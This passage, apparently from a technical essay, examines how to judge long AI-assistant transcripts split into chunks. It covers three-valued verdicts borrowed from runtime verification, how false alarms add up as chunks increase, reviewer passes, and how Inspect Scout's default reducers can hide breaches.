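Suppose an item requires a table for six at noon, and the assistant books the table in window 2 but cancels it by mistake in window 6. The item passes under the main text's rule and fails under the prompt's rule. Failing is correct here, because the user needed the table on the day. The cancellation wouldn't matter if the item only required the assistant to recommend a restaurant within 500 metres.

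Permanent marking works worst for prohibitions. The paper's example rubric items include "user only eats vegetarian food". Every item starts as unsatisfied, so a judge might mark this one satisfied when the assistant books a vegetarian restaurant in an early window. If the mark is permanent, booking a steakhouse later can't change it. The prompt's rule lets the judge correct the status, but only if the judge treats the steakhouse booking as overturning an earlier result. It would be simpler to start a prohibition as satisfied and let any breach fail it permanently.

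The two rules also lead to different errors. With permanent marking, an item wrongly marked as satisfied can't be corrected later. With reversible marking, an item satisfied in window 2 of an eight-window run is judged six more times. If each judgment had a 1% chance of wrongly reversing it, the item would have about a 6% chance of being reversed at some point. VitaBench passes a run only if every item is satisfied. With ten such items and independent errors, a perfect run would have a 45% chance of having at least one wrongly reversed, and it would then fail unless a later judge restored the item. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why the judge should have to cite the turn that undid the earlier result.

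### "Cannot tell from this chunk"

Software engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. In runtime verification, a program called a monitor checks a running system against a formal rule, often before the run has finished. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give the monitor three possible verdicts on an unfinished record:

- The rule is false if no continuation of the record could satisfy it.
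- The rule is true if every continuation would satisfy it.
- Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

One of their examples is an ordered duty that nothing bad may happen before a program has called its setup function. For the travel assistant, the bad event would be paying and the setup call would be reading back the total. Paying first makes the rule permanently false, while reading back the total first makes it true for that booking. Until one of them happens, the verdict is inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues argue that using only two verdicts is misleading, because a monitor that reports "true" whenever it has seen no violation hides the difference between a rule that can no longer be broken and one that still could be.

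The theory also explains the first two rows of the table. While a conversation is still running, a judge can establish that the assistant has broken a prohibition or reached a goal. It can't yet establish that the assistant has obeyed the prohibition or missed the goal, because later turns could change that. Elkoussy and Perez therefore wait until the run is over to check any rule that requires something to happen eventually.

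A chunk from the middle of a transcript lacks the turns before it as well as those after it. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) extends the three verdicts to a monitor with only partial knowledge of what has happened. A chunk judge would similarly have to consider every way the missing turns could have gone. At turn 41, chunk 4 may or may not have included a read-back, so the right verdict on the payment is "cannot tell". Forcing a definite answer can produce errors in both directions. In an example from *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), an ordinary monitor that couldn't see everything wrongly found one rule true and another false. Adding the third verdict made both results inconclusive.

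Language models seem to have the same trouble. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that when a judge's input lacks the decisive evidence, the judge has to rely on its prior expectations. In *trajectory-judge*, a 14-billion-parameter model saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply, and had to say whether the run was faulty. It flagged 33 of 100 faultless runs, even though its prompt said that steps it couldn't see weren't evidence of failure. The study didn't test whether a third answer would have helped.

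A strict reading of the formal definition would make nearly every chunk inconclusive, because a later chunk could contain a breach. A judge should therefore answer "no breach in this chunk" when it can see everything relevant to what the assistant did there. It should answer "cannot tell" only when a particular action depends on something outside the chunk, and it should specify what is missing. At turn 41, that would be an earlier read-back of the museum total, which the evaluator can then look for in the earlier chunks.

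The combined verdict on a prohibition is the lowest value from any chunk, where 0 means a breach, 1 means no breach and ½ means "cannot tell". The combined verdict on a goal is the highest value, where 1 means success, 0 means no success and ½ again means "cannot tell". A result of ½ means that someone still has to look for the missing evidence. A model of the system's possible behaviour, as used in *Predictive Varanus* (2026), can sometimes settle the verdict without that search. For instance, if the assistant has overspent on non-refundable tickets, no later turn can bring the total back down.

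A failed call is different from "cannot tell", and the evaluator should rerun it. Under its *Scoring Policy*, UK AISI's evaluation framework Inspect marks a grader's answer as unscored if it can't extract a verdict, and leaves that result out of the metrics. This is reasonable for one sample among many, but if the call for chunk 4 failed and the evaluator left it out, they would miss both breaches in that chunk, the second steakhouse and the first hotel.

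### How false alarms add up

If any alarm fails the transcript, longer transcripts are more likely to fail by mistake. With K chunks and an independent chance p of a false alarm in each, a transcript with no breaches fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

At p = 3% per chunk, the chance of at least one false alarm is 17% for the travel conversation's six chunks and 70% for a transcript of 40 chunks. Asking about eight rubric items separately, with the same 3% risk in each of 48 calls, would raise the travel conversation's risk to 77%. To keep the risk for 40 chunks below 5%, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.13% per chunk.

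A small test can't establish a false-alarm rate as low as 0.13%. When *trajectory-judge* showed the same 14-billion-parameter model every step and told it to check each one, the model raised no false alarms on 100 faultless runs. The true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% interval. A chunk judge with that rate would wrongly fail 77% of compliant 40-chunk transcripts. Ruling out a rate above 0.13% would take about 2,300 compliant chunks without a false alarm.

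False alarms can also make a judge seem better at catching breaches than it is. A judge that flagged 3% of chunks at random would flag at least one chunk in about 70% of 40-chunk transcripts, whether or not they contained a breach. For this reason, *trajectory-judge* compares how often a judge flags a run with an added fault and how often it flags the same run without the fault. With real transcripts, the evaluator can count a breach as caught only if the judge flagged the right turn.

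Errors in chunks from the same transcript are unlikely to be independent. If they always occurred together, the risk of failing a compliant transcript would stay at 3% however many chunks there were, but partial correlation is more realistic. Suppose one transcript in ten has a vaguely worded rule that gives each chunk a 21% chance of a false alarm, and the rate is 1% in the others. The average is still 3%, but that risk is 13% for six chunks and 40% for 40. The evaluator wrongly fails fewer transcripts than it would if errors were independent, but those with the vague rule usually have several alarms, which can look like strong evidence of a violation. An invented constraint in the pinned block would have the same effect.

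Requiring two alarms before failing a transcript is a poor solution. With independent errors, 34% of compliant 40-chunk transcripts would still fail. If the judge caught the only breach in a transcript, the transcript would still pass unless another chunk raised a false alarm. Such transcripts would pass about 30% of the time with 40 chunks and 86% of the time with six.

A second look at the flagged turns works better. Suppose a reviewer upholds one in five false alarms and 95% of real breaches. The false-alarm rate drops from 3% to 0.6% per chunk, and the chance of wrongly flagging a compliant transcript drops to 3.5% for six chunks and 21% for 40. However, the reviewer also dismisses 5% of the real breaches the first judge caught. A 40-chunk transcript has only 1.2 false alarms on average, so the reviewer can read much more context for each, including the original message that set the rule.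 The reviewer could also handle the "cannot tell" verdicts.

These figures assume that the reviewer doesn't repeat the first judge's mistakes. In *trajectory-judge*, a majority vote over three samples from the same judge brought no measurable gain over a single sample. A different model, a person or the same model with the missing context would be a better reviewer. The remedy for the vague rule is to fix its wording and rerun the chunks.

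### Inspect Scout's default rules

When Inspect Scout splits a transcript into segments, it combines their results with a function called a reducer. Meridian Labs chose a default reducer for each type of answer. Each default suits some questions, but none can account for whether the question is about a prohibition, a goal or a total.

| Answer type | Default | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes if any segment says yes | "Did every hotel stay within the cap?" gets a yes from five segments, which hides the breach in the sixth |
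| Number | Mean | Compliance scores of 10 in five segments and 1 in the sixth average 8.5 |
| One label | Most common label | Five segments marked "compliant" outvote one marked "breach" |
| Several labels | Every label that any segment gave | An itinerary that early segments list as missing stays missing after the assistant sends it |
| Structured data | Value from the last segment | A breach in chunk 4 disappears if chunk 6 is clean |
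| Text | A model combines the segments' answers | The model sees the answers and explanations, so it can't match a payment to a read-back that no judge mentioned |

The default for yes-or-no answers works well for prohibitions if "yes" means a breach, as in "Did the assistant book any hotel above the cap?" It also works for goals if "yes" means success. It works badly if "yes" means the assistant complied with a rule, because one compliant segment is then enough for the whole transcript to pass.

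Adding a third answer can change the combining rule without the evaluator noticing. Scout's yes-or-no type does not allow "cannot tell". An evaluator could instead use the labels "breach", "no breach" and "cannot tell", but Scout would then combine them by majority vote by default, with ties going to the last result. Meridian Labs also gives an example of a structured answer with the options "YES", "NO" and "UNSURE", for which the default keeps only the last segment's value. Either way, the breaches in chunk 4 would not appear in the travel assistant's result. The evaluator can avoid this by having each judge return 0, ½ or 1 as a number and replacing the mean with Scout's minimum for prohibitions or its maximum for goals.

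Meridian Labs lists no built-in reducer that adds numbers. For the $2,000 budget, the default reducer would report average spending of about $348 per chunk, which is under the limit. The evaluator can write a custom reducer that adds the payments and subtracts the refunds, or one that matches payments with read-backs. But Scout applies reducers only to segments of the same agent's record. If one sub-agent booked the flights and another booked the hotels, the evaluator would have to add up their spending afterwards.
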